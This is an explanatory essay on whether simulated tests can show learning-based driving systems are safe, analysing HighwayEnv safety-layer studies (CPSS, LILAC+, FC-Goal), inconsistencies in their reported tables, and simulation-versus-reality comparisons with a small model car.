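# Can simulated tests show that a learning-based driving system is safe when conditions change and its perception is noisy?

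## What is being tested, and what would make the test valid?

An automated driving system controls a vehicle's steering, speed and braking without continuous human input. In a learning-based system, a program learns some of the driving rules from recorded driving or from practice, instead of engineers writing them all by hand. The result is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the vehicle observes into a driving action. In reinforcement learning, the program learns from practice. It tries an action, receives a number (the reward) that scores the outcome, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Without safeguards, it learns to avoid crashes by crashing during practice. Safe learning methods train or adapt a policy while keeping dangerous actions within stated limits. Many add a safety layer, or shield, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces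 those it classifies as unsafe.

Researchers test these methods almost entirely in simulation because some situations are too dangerous to stage and road testing is slow. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced one of the field's standard simulators, gives the example of a child running into the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, points out that showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and that a software change can require new evidence. How much we can learn about a real car from a simulated result depends on what happens inside the test.

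### One simulated merge

The small test merge-v0 has all the usual parts. It belongs to HighwayEnv (also written highway-env), a free simulator of simplified traffic. Timofey Tomashevskiy of McMaster University used merge-v0 in three 2026 studies of safe learning. In HighwayEnv's source code, an access ramp joins a two-lane road after 230 metres and ends at an obstacle 80 metres later. The tested car starts in the right-hand lane at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Three other cars share the main road, and a fourth comes down the ramp at 20 metres per second.

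The policy receives an observation once a second. The default observation in HighwayEnv's *Merge* is a grid of times to collision. For each nearby lane and several speeds the car might adopt, it gives the number of seconds until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. HighwayEnv's *Observations* gives the example of a vehicle 25 metres ahead travelling at 15 metres per second. The tested car would hit it in 5 seconds at 20 metres per second, or in 2.5 seconds at 25 metres per second.

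The policy then proposes one of a few manoeuvres, such as speeding up, and the safety layer estimates its risk. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), the estimate uses predicted collisions, the gaps in front and behind, and the time to collision. If the estimated risk is below a threshold, the car carries out the proposed manoeuvre. Otherwise, the layer substitutes the lowest-risk manoeuvre that passes the check. If none passes, the car executes a fallback, a conservative action such as braking in lane. Braking in lane may cause a crash if a lorry is close behind, so it matters whether the fallback is feasible, meaning that it would keep the vehicle safe from its present state, given the real road, traffic and vehicle limits.

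The tested car then carries out its action while all other vehicles follow their default behaviour until the next decision (HighwayEnv, *Make your own environment*), here for 15 small time steps. The run ends when the car collides or passes the 370-metre mark. At a steady 30 metres per second, reaching the mark takes a little over eleven seconds, so a run holds about eleven decisions. Collisions are rare in such short runs, so Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, also counts near misses, moments when the closest vehicle comes inside a safety margin.

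Even at this scale, a test may not match its description. HighwayEnv's *Environments* and Tomashevskiy's *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) both describe the task as merging from an on-ramp, but the source code puts the tested car on the main road, where it has to make room for a merging car. Unless the experiments changed that layout, they measured the tested car's ability to yield rather than to merge.

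### Reward, cost and budget

The mathematical frame for all this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where every car is and how fast it moves), a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward. In merge-v0 the reward includes up to 0.2 for speed, 0.1 for keeping right and a penalty of 1 for a collision, before rescaling. Since these sit on one scale, a learner can in principle trade safety for speed. A constrained Markov decision process, the standard form in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), keeps the two apart by adding a safety cost and a budget:

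$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T\,]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,c_1+c_2+\dots+c_T\,]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, *T* the number of steps in a run and *d* the budget. Each *r* is the reward at one step, each *c* is the safety cost at that step (say, 1 for a near miss), and 𝔼 is the average over many runs under the policy. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average total safety cost within the budget.

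A safety budget that limits only the average across runs can still permit a very dangerous run. If it allows an average of one near miss per run, a policy that drives 99 clean runs and then has 100 near misses in the next one meets it exactly. This is the usual argument for adding a safety layer, or shield, which acts on single decisions. One of Tomashevskiy's layers divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left to set the risk limit for the next action, with a stricter limit in dense or fast-changing traffic. The proof that every executed action respects its limit assumes that an acceptable fallback exists in every state the car reaches. Any shield also needs some model of which actions are unsafe in which states, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the technique, treats this requirement as unavoidable.

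So far the rules of the world have stayed fixed, but on a real road they change. Nonstationarity means that traffic, road, weather, sensing or rules change over time, so that past experience no longer describes present conditions. The context is the set of conditions that determines how traffic behaves and what is dangerous. The car may observe some of these conditions and have to infer the rest. In Tomashevskiy's merge tests, the context consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the amount of sensor noise, and the simulator changes these during a run. One of the systems, LILAC+, detects the current context partly by reading the simulator's own setting, which is not available to a car on a real road.

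Perception error is any difference between the true scene and the driving system's estimate of it, such as a missed pedestrian, a phantom car, or a vehicle detected in the wrong place or too late. Whether a test contains such errors depends largely on the kind of simulator.

### Three kinds of simulator

Abstract traffic simulators such as HighwayEnv skip sensing. The policy can receive a table with the exact position and speed of each nearby car, unless the experimenter adds errors. These simulators suit reinforcement learning, which needs many runs, and they isolate decision-making from perception.

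Other simulators render sensor data. CARLA builds a three-dimensional town in a video-game engine, with scripted traffic, pedestrians and weather, and produces the images that a camera on the car would record. CARLA's *Sensors and data* now also lists lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and radar. The driving system has to find the other cars in this data, so it makes its own perception errors, though on artificial scenes. An experimenter can also switch these errors off by using pseudo-sensors that give the true depth and object class of every pixel. Dosovitskiy and colleagues included these from the start to control for the role of perception.

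A newer group starts from recorded driving. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns the camera and lidar logs of a real drive into a three-dimensional scene and renders it again from wherever the tested car goes. The images look far more like real ones, but their quality drops as the car leaves the recorded path, because the logs contain no views from there. AETHER therefore marks each step as trusted or not, according to how well the driving system's own object detector still works at that distance from the path. The trusted zone reached 3 metres to either side for one tested system and 2 metres for another. *DriveE2E* (2025) mixes the groups by taking traffic that roadside sensors recorded at real intersections and running it in digital copies of those intersections inside CARLA.

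### Closed loop and replay

The merge above is a closed-loop test, meaning that the system's actions change what it observes next. If the car brakes, the gap ahead grows and the car behind has to respond. In replay, or open-loop testing, the system watches a fixed recording that its decisions can't change, and researchers compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. The two methods can give very different results. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, says this is partly because replay scores a policy in situations the human driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations that its own actions led to. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the distance between planned and recorded paths bears no meaningful relation to closed-loop driving quality, and the top open-loop method in a 2023 competition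 drove poorly in closed-loop testing.

A hybrid of the two is easy to overlook. The tested car moves freely and its camera images change to match, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever it does. *Lao Siji* (2026), for example, reports closed-loop results from a simulator, AlpaSim, in which the other agents replay the log. Li and colleagues measured how this affects collision counts by running four driving systems through 656 pairs of episodes, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that brakes for the tested car. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with traffic that brakes. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end crashes, in which a replayed vehicle drove into the tested car, which had slowed or left its recorded path. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could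 be due to chance.

### Valid for which claim?

Whether a test is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. Replayed traffic makes a test invalid for counting collisions, but a reader who wanted only a rough ranking of the four systems would have lost little by relying on it. The systems came out in the same order under both kinds of traffic, although neighbours in that order were too close to separate. The same principle applies to the reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the corresponding real one. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a study of artificial rain in sensor tests, draws on earlier work to argue that this gap has to be small enough for the task at hand. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues more generally that getting from a test result to a weighty conclusion seldom takes only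 one step, and that every step needs its own evidence.

For safe learning in driving, four claims are worth keeping apart.

1. The mechanism claim: in this simulator, the safety layer reduces collisions. Running the same policy with and without the layer can settle it.
2. The ranking claim: systems that do better in the simulator also do better on the road. The simulated numbers may all be wrong, so long as the errors leave the order intact. Checking this takes several systems, each of them driven in both settings.
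3. The failure claim: a particular failure found in simulation would also occur in reality, or one that never appears in simulation would not occur there either. The natural evidence is a set of matched runs, simulated and physical, of the same situation.
4. The crash-rate claim: within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers intend it for), the vehicle crashes less often than some stated number per kilometre. This also requires knowing how often the road produces each kind of situation.

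Strong evidence for the mechanism claim may have no bearing on the crash-rate claim. In merge-v0, Tomashevskiy's budget-based layer cut the average collision rate from 0.1119 to 0.0120. The learned policy was the same with and without the layer, so the layer caused the drop. But 0.0120 is not an estimate of the road crash rate, because the experimenter chose how dense the traffic was and how often it changed, and other choices would have given the same car a different rate. If the figure is the share of runs that end in a collision, and a run covers the default 340 metres, it amounts to a crash about every 28 kilometres, too often for any company to put the car on the road. More runs would make the merge-v0 rate more precise but would not help estimate the road rate. The 89 percent reduction would carry over only if road crashes had the same mix of causes as merge-v0 crashes, but the simulated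 policy receives exact positions, so it never misses a car because of sun glare.

### False confidence and false alarms

A simulated test can be wrong about a failure in two ways. It gives false confidence if the system passes in simulation but would fail in reality, and it raises a false alarm if the system fails in simulation but would not fail in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues link false confidence to simulators that present easier conditions than real roads, and note that false alarms lead engineers to look for defects in the car that are actually in the simulator.

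The crashes in which a replayed vehicle ran into a slowing car are probably mostly false alarms, since most real drivers would have braked. Merge-v0 has another cause of false alarms. HighwayEnv's *Neighbour vehicles* explains that the traffic cars in merge-v0 look for neighbours only on their own road segment, so they do not detect a car just across a segment boundary. HighwayEnv's *Release Notes* for July 2026 acknowledge that this made other vehicles crash more often than they should. The maintainers fixed the fault in a new version, merge-v1, and left merge-v0 unchanged so that older results stay reproducible. The fault does not undermine the mechanism claim, because the cars with and without the safety layer meet the same faulty traffic. However, some of the crashes that the layer prevents may be ones that no human driver would have caused.

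A false alarm leaves a recorded crash that somebody can examine. *SimFusion* (2026), which searches for failures with a simple simulator and a more detailed one together, repeated every failure from the simple simulator in the detailed one before counting it. This removes false alarms that occur only in the simple simulator. It cannot detect false confidence, because it does not rerun scenarios that pass in the simple simulator.

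## What have recent simulated tests of safe learning found?

In 2026 Tomashevskiy tested three safety layers, CPSS, LILAC+ and FC-Goal, in HighwayEnv. In the main comparison for each, collisions or other safety violations fell by more than 90 percent with the layer on. All three layers adjust their limits as traffic changes. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from that adjustment and how much any safety layer would provide.

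The idea of adapting limits to conditions is a few years older. *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented CASRL, which infers hidden conditions from what has happened so far in a run. It starts with a rough model, learned under normal conditions, of how a robot responds to commands. During the run, a neural network estimates how far present conditions depart from that model and corrects its predictions. A planner then samples sequences of actions and heavily penalises any that look unsafe under either the corrected or the uncorrected model. Using both models adds protection while the correction is still unreliable. The tests did not involve driving. One used a pole attached to a cart, with weights and pole length that changed from run to run, and the other used a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient whose head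 moves. In the pole task, most violations occurred when the weights and length were furthest from those used to learn the rough model.

### CPSS: dividing a safety budget by the steps left

CPSS, the budget-based layer from the merge example, stands for Constraint Projection Safety Shield. It limits the next action as follows:

$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t+\epsilon}\times g(d_t,\Delta_t)$$

Here τ_t is the highest safety cost allowed for the next action, *B* is the budget for the run, *C_t* is the cost so far, and *T* − *t* is the number of steps left. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The factor *g* is at most 1 and shrinks in dense traffic (*d_t*) or when the density has just changed (Δ_t). In the merge task, the cost measures closeness to other vehicles. If the policy's action would have a cost above τ_t, CPSS instead executes the manoeuvre with the lowest predicted proximity risk.

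With a budget of 1.1 for a run of 11 steps and *g* equal to 1, the first limit is 0.1. If the first action has a cost of 0.04, the ten remaining steps share 1.06 and the limit rises to 0.106. If its cost is 0.3, the limit falls to 0.08. The budget part of the limit falls only after an action's cost exceeds its limit, either because even the fallback was too risky or because the cost estimate was too low. Otherwise it stays level or rises, so the formula is more lenient than Tomashevskiy's description of CPSS as a layer that tightens after cost has accumulated. The paper's safety theorem assumes that no action exceeds its limit for either reason, so under its assumptions only the traffic factor *g* can make CPSS stricter.

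The learned policy in these tests is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each available manoeuvre and picks the highest. The same trained network drove with and without CPSS on four HighwayEnv tasks, each at four levels of nonstationarity: stationary, mild, average and high. These are the collision rates averaged over the four levels:

| Task | Without CPSS | With CPSS | Reduction |
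|---|---|---|---|
| merge-v0 | 0.1119 | 0.0120 | 89.3% |
| highway-v0 | 0.0855 | 0.0051 | 94.1% |
| intersection-v0 | 0.0450 | 0.0073 | 83.8% |
| racetrack-v0 | 0.0863 | 0.0032 | 96.3% |
| Average | 0.0822 | 0.0069 | 91.6% |

CPSS reduced collisions less when conditions changed most. It cut the average collision rate across the four tasks by 98 percent, to 0.0015, when nothing changed, which is the easiest case for a safety layer. At the highest level of change, the case CPSS was meant for, it cut the average rate by 88 percent, to 0.0100. In merge-v0 at that level, the rate fell by only 22 percent, from 0.0254 to 0.0198.

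This experiment compared CPSS only with an unprotected car. A layer with one constant limit might have done just as well, so the results don't show that either the budget or the traffic factor matters.

### LILAC+: adding the context

LILAC+ is compared with a constant-limit method that keeps the budget and adds information about the context. A detector supplies the current context, and a simple forecaster predicts the next ones from how often each context has followed another, with a bias towards no change.

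The forecast sets minimum gaps and times to collision, which become stricter when dense or aggressive traffic is on the way. LILAC+ also divides the forecast change in context by the largest recent change that the layer handled without resorting to its fallback. If this ratio, ρ, is above 1, conditions may be changing faster than the system can cope with, and the limits tighten again. Tomashevskiy calls the denominator the agent's adaptation capacity, although it reflects how well the safety layer has coped lately and not how fast the policy learns. Finally, the budget gives a limit for each action, much as in CPSS:

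$$\tau_t=\frac{B_t}{N_t+\epsilon}\times\frac{1}{1+\alpha R_t+\beta\max(0,\rho_t-1)}$$

*B_t* is the remaining budget, *N_t* is the number of steps left, and *R_t* is the predicted risk, which grows with density, aggressiveness and noise. The constants α and β set how strongly the limit reacts. For example, if α*R_t* is 1 and ρ is below 1, the next action may use only half of its even share of the budget. The car executes an action only if the action satisfies all of these limits.

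Tomashevskiy compared three versions in merge-v0 under strong nonstationarity, with 30 runs from 10 random seeds (separate trainings that start from different random numbers). The main measure, the number of time steps with a safety violation, averaged 165.10 without constraints, 4.76 with fixed constraints (the same in every context), and 1.55 with the full adaptive set. Fixed constraints achieved 98 percent of the reduction that the adaptive set achieved. The adaptive set removed two-thirds of the violations that remained under fixed constraints.

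The fixed constraints reduced the car's reward by about a third, from 177.56 to 119.48. It then fell further, to 109.70.

The last drop in violations, from 4.76 to 1.55, may not be due to adaptation. Reward fell too, and a stricter fixed limit would usually lower both. However, average clearance, the buffer around the car, was lower with adaptive constraints than with fixed ones (1,913 against 2,024), which is evidence against this explanation because LILAC+ did not simply keep a larger distance. A researcher could test the two explanations by running the fixed constraints at several levels of strictness and comparing violations at equal reward.

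### FC-Goal: forecasting the next runs

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes FC-Goal (Future Constraint Goals), in which the context can change between runs but not within one. At the start of a run, a neural network compresses the first few observed movements into a short list of numbers that represents the context. Another network forecasts the contexts of at least ten future runs and puts a region of uncertainty around each forecast. The paper names CASRL as one of its closest predecessors and describes forecasting as the main difference, since CASRL infers only the present conditions.

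Safety here means positive clearance. The layer takes the distance to each surrounding vehicle and subtracts a safe distance that grows with speed:

$$d_t=\min_j\big[\text{dist}(\text{car},j)-(d_0+h v_t)\big]$$

With a base distance *d₀* of 5 metres, a headway *h* of one second and a speed *v* of 30 metres per second (values chosen only for illustration), the car needs 35 metres. A vehicle 40 metres away leaves a clearance of 5 metres. A third network predicts a cautious, low estimate of future clearance. The action filter samples many sequences of steering, throttle and braking, works out where each would take the car, and keeps those that satisfy

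$$\min_{k\le n}\ \inf_{z\in Z_{i+k}}\big(\hat d^{(q)}(s_{t+k},z)-\epsilon\big)\ge 0$$

The cautious clearance estimate *d̂* must stay above a small margin ε at each of the next *n* steps, even in the worst context *z* within the uncertainty region *Z*. If no sequence meets this condition, the car brakes and keeps its lane.

The subscripts are puzzling because step *t* + *k* lies within the current run *i*, but the region *Z* with subscript *i* + *k* is for several runs later. The filter therefore guards the next few seconds of driving against contexts that the design does not allow until later runs. The paper's safety theorem instead uses the region for the current run. It is also unclear what the learned policy contributes once the filter is on, because the published procedure picks the safe sequence with the best progress and smoothness but doesn't specify where the policy's proposal is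 used. If the proposal isn't used, turning on the filter replaces the learned driver with a planner, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of filtering.

Tomashevskiy trained DQN and a second common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Each had three seeds. The experiment varied the probability that the context persists from one run to the next. Collision rates in merge-v0, in percent, were:

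| Probability that context persists | DQN, filter off | DQN, filter on | PPO, filter off | PPO, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.55 | 0.21 | 5.44 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 9.34 | 0.12 | 5.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.85 | 9.90 | 0.74 | 10.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 18.83 | 0.20 | 16.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 19.12 | 0.95 | 16.56 | 0.20 |

As switching became more frequent, the collision rate without the filter about tripled, although some of that rise may come from the contexts the car met rather than from change itself. With the filter, the collision rate always stayed below 1 percent, including at 0.70 and 0.50, which were not used for tuning. Reward usually rose slightly, unlike in LILAC+.

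A second experiment, at a persistence probability of 0.70, adds the parts of the system one at a time and averages over the two algorithms:

| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint that follows the current context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecast context, uncalibrated | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full system, with calibrated uncertainty | 0.21% | 11.73 |

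In FC-Goal, the fixed constraint accounts for 62 percent of the total reduction, compared with 98 percent in LILAC+. Following the current context accounts for another 23 percent. Forecasting, the idea in the paper's title, adds only 4 percent, and the calibration step, which adjusts the size of the uncertainty regions to past forecasting errors, adds the remaining 11 percent. FC-Goal therefore provides better evidence for adaptation than LILAC+ does, but most of that evidence concerns knowing the current context and allowing for error, and little of it concerns forecasting itself.

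### Information that no car could have

The LILAC+ detector reads the context setting, which only a simulator can supply. Researchers call such facts privileged information. A real car would have to infer how aggressive other drivers are from a few seconds of their driving, and estimate the noise in its sensors from the same noisy sensors. A merge-v0 run has about eleven decisions, so the context could easily change again before the car had detected the first change.

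Accurate context detection is a stated condition of the safety argument for LILAC+, and the tests meet it automatically because the detector reads the simulator's setting. The detector therefore receives the right answer even for shifts that were left out of training. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that wrong detection could produce the wrong constraints, but this experiment could not measure how much harm that would do. Reading the setting has a limited effect on the main result, because 98 percent of the reduction in violations came from fixed constraints, which don't use the context.

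In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tell their algorithms whenever the task changes, so that they can test learning and memory separately from detection. Their simulated robots lose a leg and get it back, or switch from one household task to another. Even with this information, existing methods generally failed to both stay safe and remember earlier tasks. CPO, a standard safe-learning method, broke its safety limit more often after the task changed, although the definition of safety stayed the same. This happened again when it returned to an earlier task.

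*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) compared a safety shield with six rival methods that were given the true values of hidden quantities such as gravity, friction and mass. The shield had to infer these quantities from the robot's recent movements. It modelled the robot's behaviour as a weighted mixture of learned patterns and updated the weights as new data arrived. The hidden quantities ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and from 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5 in the final tests, which also added obstacles. The shielded robots still had low violation rates and performed their tasks well, while rivals with similarly low rates performed worse on the tasks. This advantage can't come from privileged information, because only the rivals had it. The tests used simple simulated robots and three seeds per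 method, so the result has no direct bearing on cars.

Like FC-Goal, the method in Tomashevskiy's study of adjustment speed infers its context from observed movements, but its gains are much smaller. In merge-v0 with very frequent switching, it cut the violation rate in the 1,000 steps after a change from 0.0690 to 0.0440, a reduction of 36 percent. The shield alone did better than the full method on the other two measures, with a peak violation rate of 0.0335 against 0.0535 and a rate later after a change of 0.0308 against 0.0402. Because the measures differ from those for LILAC+, the smaller gain can't be attributed to the lack of privileged context. The study does show that adding an adaptive part to a working shield can make it worse on some measures.

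### Do the published numbers agree with each other?

Several of the tables contain entries that are hard to reconcile, and some of them affect how to read the results.

The CPSS study presents its four levels as increasing nonstationarity. These labels may describe how much the experimenter changed the traffic, but they do not describe how dangerous it became. Averaged over the four tasks, the unprotected car's collision rate was 0.075 in the stationary case, 0.074 at the mild level, 0.098 at the average level and 0.082 at the highest. From the stationary case to the highest level, the rate fell from 0.1000 to 0.0254 in merge-v0 but rose from 0.0700 to 0.1867 in racetrack-v0.

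The standard deviations are also odd. For the unprotected car in merge-v0, the collision rate, proximity risk and minimum distance to another vehicle all have the same standard deviations at the four levels: 0.041, 0.046, 0.049 and 0.083. These quantities have different units and very different sizes (a collision rate of 0.1 and a distance of 11, for example), so their standard deviations would not be expected to match. Some of the averages share digits as well. At the mild, average and high levels, the collision rates are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254, and the minimum distances are 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41. In another table, the distances under average nonstationarity match those that the appendix lists for the highest level.

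Copying mistakes could explain all of this. Tomashevskiy describes a code package that regenerates the CPSS tables, which another researcher could use to check. With the merge-v0 entries left out, the average collision rate on the other three tasks still falls from 0.072 to 0.005, a reduction of 93 percent, so the headline result doesn't depend on those entries.

FC-Goal reports conflicting results for the merge-v0 road layout. Across the ten settings in its merge-v0 sweep, the rates average 11.76 percent without the filter and 0.34 percent with it. A separate table comparing four road layouts lists 14.76 and 1.88 percent for merge-v0. The filtered rates in the sweep cannot average 1.88 percent, because the highest is 0.95 percent. The table's highway-v0 row, however, lists exactly 11.76 and 0.34 percent. Either the table's merge-v0 and highway-v0 rows are swapped, or the sweep results are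 for highway-v0.

The CPSS paper offers slight evidence that FC-Goal's DQN results, supposedly for merge-v0, are actually for highway-v0. With CPSS on, the collision rates on highway-v0 are 0.20, 0.13, 0.75 and 0.95 percent, in order of increasing change. FC-Goal's DQN rates with the filter on are 0.21, 0.12, 0.74 and 0.95 percent at persistence probabilities of 1.00, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.50. The minimum distances are also close, and both papers give 11.50 at the last setting. Two different safety layers on two different roads would be unlikely to agree this well. Until somebody explains the overlap, it is safer not to treat the two studies as independent confirmation of each other.

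If the sweep does describe highway-v0, the filter still works on both roads, with a reduction of 97 percent on one and 87 percent on the other. Either way, Tomashevskiy's smaller claim that the reduction was usually more than 97 percent needs correcting, because the reduction exceeds that figure in only five of the ten settings.

LILAC+ reports an average of 1.55 violations with adaptive constraints, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across 30 runs. The count in a single run must be a whole number, and whole numbers that average 1.55 have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5. Each of the 30 values must therefore be an average over several runs. This is a legitimate way to report results, but the small standard deviation doesn't measure how much the count varies from one drive to the next.

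### What the results leave out

The main results tables for the three systems omit prediction error, fallback feasibility and computing time per decision. Without prediction error, readers can't tell whether the traffic forecasts were accurate or whether the layers would have done as well with poor ones. LILAC+ reports a total of about 750 hours of processor time for all its experiments, but readers can't work out from that total how long a single decision takes.

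The missing fallback data matter most for the theorems. The guarantees for LILAC+ and CPSS assume that an acceptable action always exists. FC-Goal's theorem assumes that the filter finds a safe sequence, and it does not cover the braking manoeuvre that follows if there is none. Failures of these assumptions would be easy to count in a simulator. Kwon and colleagues handle this problem more openly. If no sampled action passes their check, the robot takes the one with the best safety score, and their bound on the violation rate includes an extra term for these cases. They also report that running time rose by 5 to 45 percent per run and that 7 to 29 percent of steps triggered the full safety check.

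A related number is the intervention rate, the share of decisions in which the layer overrules the policy. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) uses a high rate as a sign that shield and policy no longer fit together. The rate also appears in a CPSS theorem, which limits the reward lost to shielding:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\eta\,\Delta_r}{1-\gamma}$$

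Here η is the highest probability of an intervention at any step, Δ_r is the most reward that one intervention can lose, and γ, a number just below 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.99, the loss can be as large as 100 times ηΔ_r. The CPSS tables give neither η nor the reward, so the reader can't calculate this maximum loss or tell whether the protected car still drove at a sensible speed.

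A robot can be safe by not doing its job. In one benchmark by Coursey and colleagues, a robot arm has to move objects without tipping over a coffee mug. Their own safe method cut the total safety cost from about 112,000 to 25,000 compared with an ordinary learner, but it succeeded only 14 percent of the time, against 89 percent for the ordinary learner. The LILAC+ results at least show the drop in reward.

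Simulated tests can also show which interventions are needed to prevent a crash, which an average collision rate can't. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a hazard from real driving logs in which a vehicle from the side enters the path of a car approaching a red light. In closed-loop simulation, the original policy crashes, and three brief corrections prevent the crash. Removing either of the first two causes the collision again, while removing the third only leaves the cars closer together.

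Tomashevskiy acknowledges many of these gaps. The LILAC+ paper calls for closer analysis of prediction error, fallback feasibility and computing overhead, and for more realistic perception uncertainty and stronger rival methods. The CPSS paper notes short training, few seeds and a fallback that relied on the simulator's short list of manoeuvres. The stated limit of the FC-Goal tests is that they varied how often the context changed but did not isolate which part of it changed. The problem extends beyond one author's work. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), many existing safe-learning systems for driving remain best suited to fairly structured and well-defined traffic.

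### Which claim the evidence supports

The evidence supports the claim that a safety layer reduces collisions in HighwayEnv. CPSS provides the clearest evidence because the systems it compared differed only in that layer, and collisions fell in all 16 combinations of task and level of change. The inconsistencies would overturn this result only if they affected nearly every entry in the same direction. The fixed constraints in LILAC+ and FC-Goal also support the claim.

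The narrower claim that adaptive limits beat fixed ones has some support. FC-Goal's component results favour adaptation fairly strongly, but they rest on three seeds per algorithm, and it is unclear which road the figures come from. In LILAC+, the advantage of adaptive limits is small in absolute terms and depends on a detector that could not be used in a real car.

None of the three studies used a physical vehicle, so they provide no evidence for the ranking, failure or crash-rate claims. The ranking claim also lacks the simulated comparison it needs, because Tomashevskiy's experiments compare each layer only with an unprotected car, with fixed limits or with reduced versions of itself, and not with another group's method such as CASRL.

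## How well do simulated results agree with real driving?

Researchers check whether a simulated result holds in reality by running the same driving system through the same situation in both settings and comparing the outcomes. Most of these comparisons involve driving systems without a safety layer. Some of those systems fail only in the simulator, while others fail only in reality.

### How often do researchers check?

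Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests from 4,195 publications. Of these, 179 (76 percent) try to reduce the gap, for instance by making simulated camera images look more like real ones, and the other 56 only measure it. Almost all the studies report some kind of validation or measurement, but they often measure something only distantly related to a test result. The largest group, 107 studies, compares sensor data or the objects a detector finds in it. Only 34 studies report a safety outcome such as the collision rate.

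Most of the measures fall into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies use more than one family, and three use all four. This is a weakness because a fault in a simulator has to pass through several stages before it changes a test result. Suppose the simulated fog is too thin. The car's detector may then find a pedestrian too early, the car may brake earlier, and a test that should have ended in a crash may end in a pass. But if the car was going slowly enough to stop anyway, the thin fog doesn't change the result. A researcher who measures only the fog can't tell whether it changed the result.

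Building a simulator from real data doesn't show that its results match real driving. If a team builds a virtual junction from recordings of real traffic, the traffic will look right, but the team must still show that a car that crashes there would also crash at the real junction. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore classified each method's inputs separately from the reference that researchers compared it with. They found a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality in 132 studies, but often of only one part, such as the camera image. The reference is real throughout (scene, sensing and vehicle control) in 55 studies, though five of those used recordings without operating any vehicle or hardware. Another 16 studies, nearly all of them attempts to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, contain no substantive evaluation.

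These numbers are counts of publications, not successes, and the search excluded unpublished industrial work. But they show that little of the research could support the failure claim, which needs matched runs that end in a pass or a fail.

### One small car, four kinds of test

The experiment that best separates the causes of disagreement comes from Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used a Donkey Car, a small model car that researchers often use for driving experiments, on two indoor tracks. It carried a camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 metres, and a motion-capture system tracked its position to within a millimetre. The same driving software ran in four modes:

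- In simulation, a computer supplied both the car's motion and its sensor data.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car drove on the real floor, but the software received simulated sensor data for the car's current position.
- In mixed reality, the real car used its real sensors, and the computer inserted virtual obstacles into the data.
- In the real tests, the car, the sensors and the obstacles were all physical.

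The researchers tested two driving systems. One was end-to-end, meaning a single neural network turned camera images into driving commands. It had learned by imitation from 50 laps of real driving in the first room. The other was modular, with one component that found obstacles by grouping nearby points in the depth data, another that planned a path around them, and a third that steered along it.

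In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight parts of the track. In the hard one, one stood on a bend and the other just after it. The third scenario used a different room, with an unfamiliar background, floor colour and lane markings. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and scenario | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
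| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

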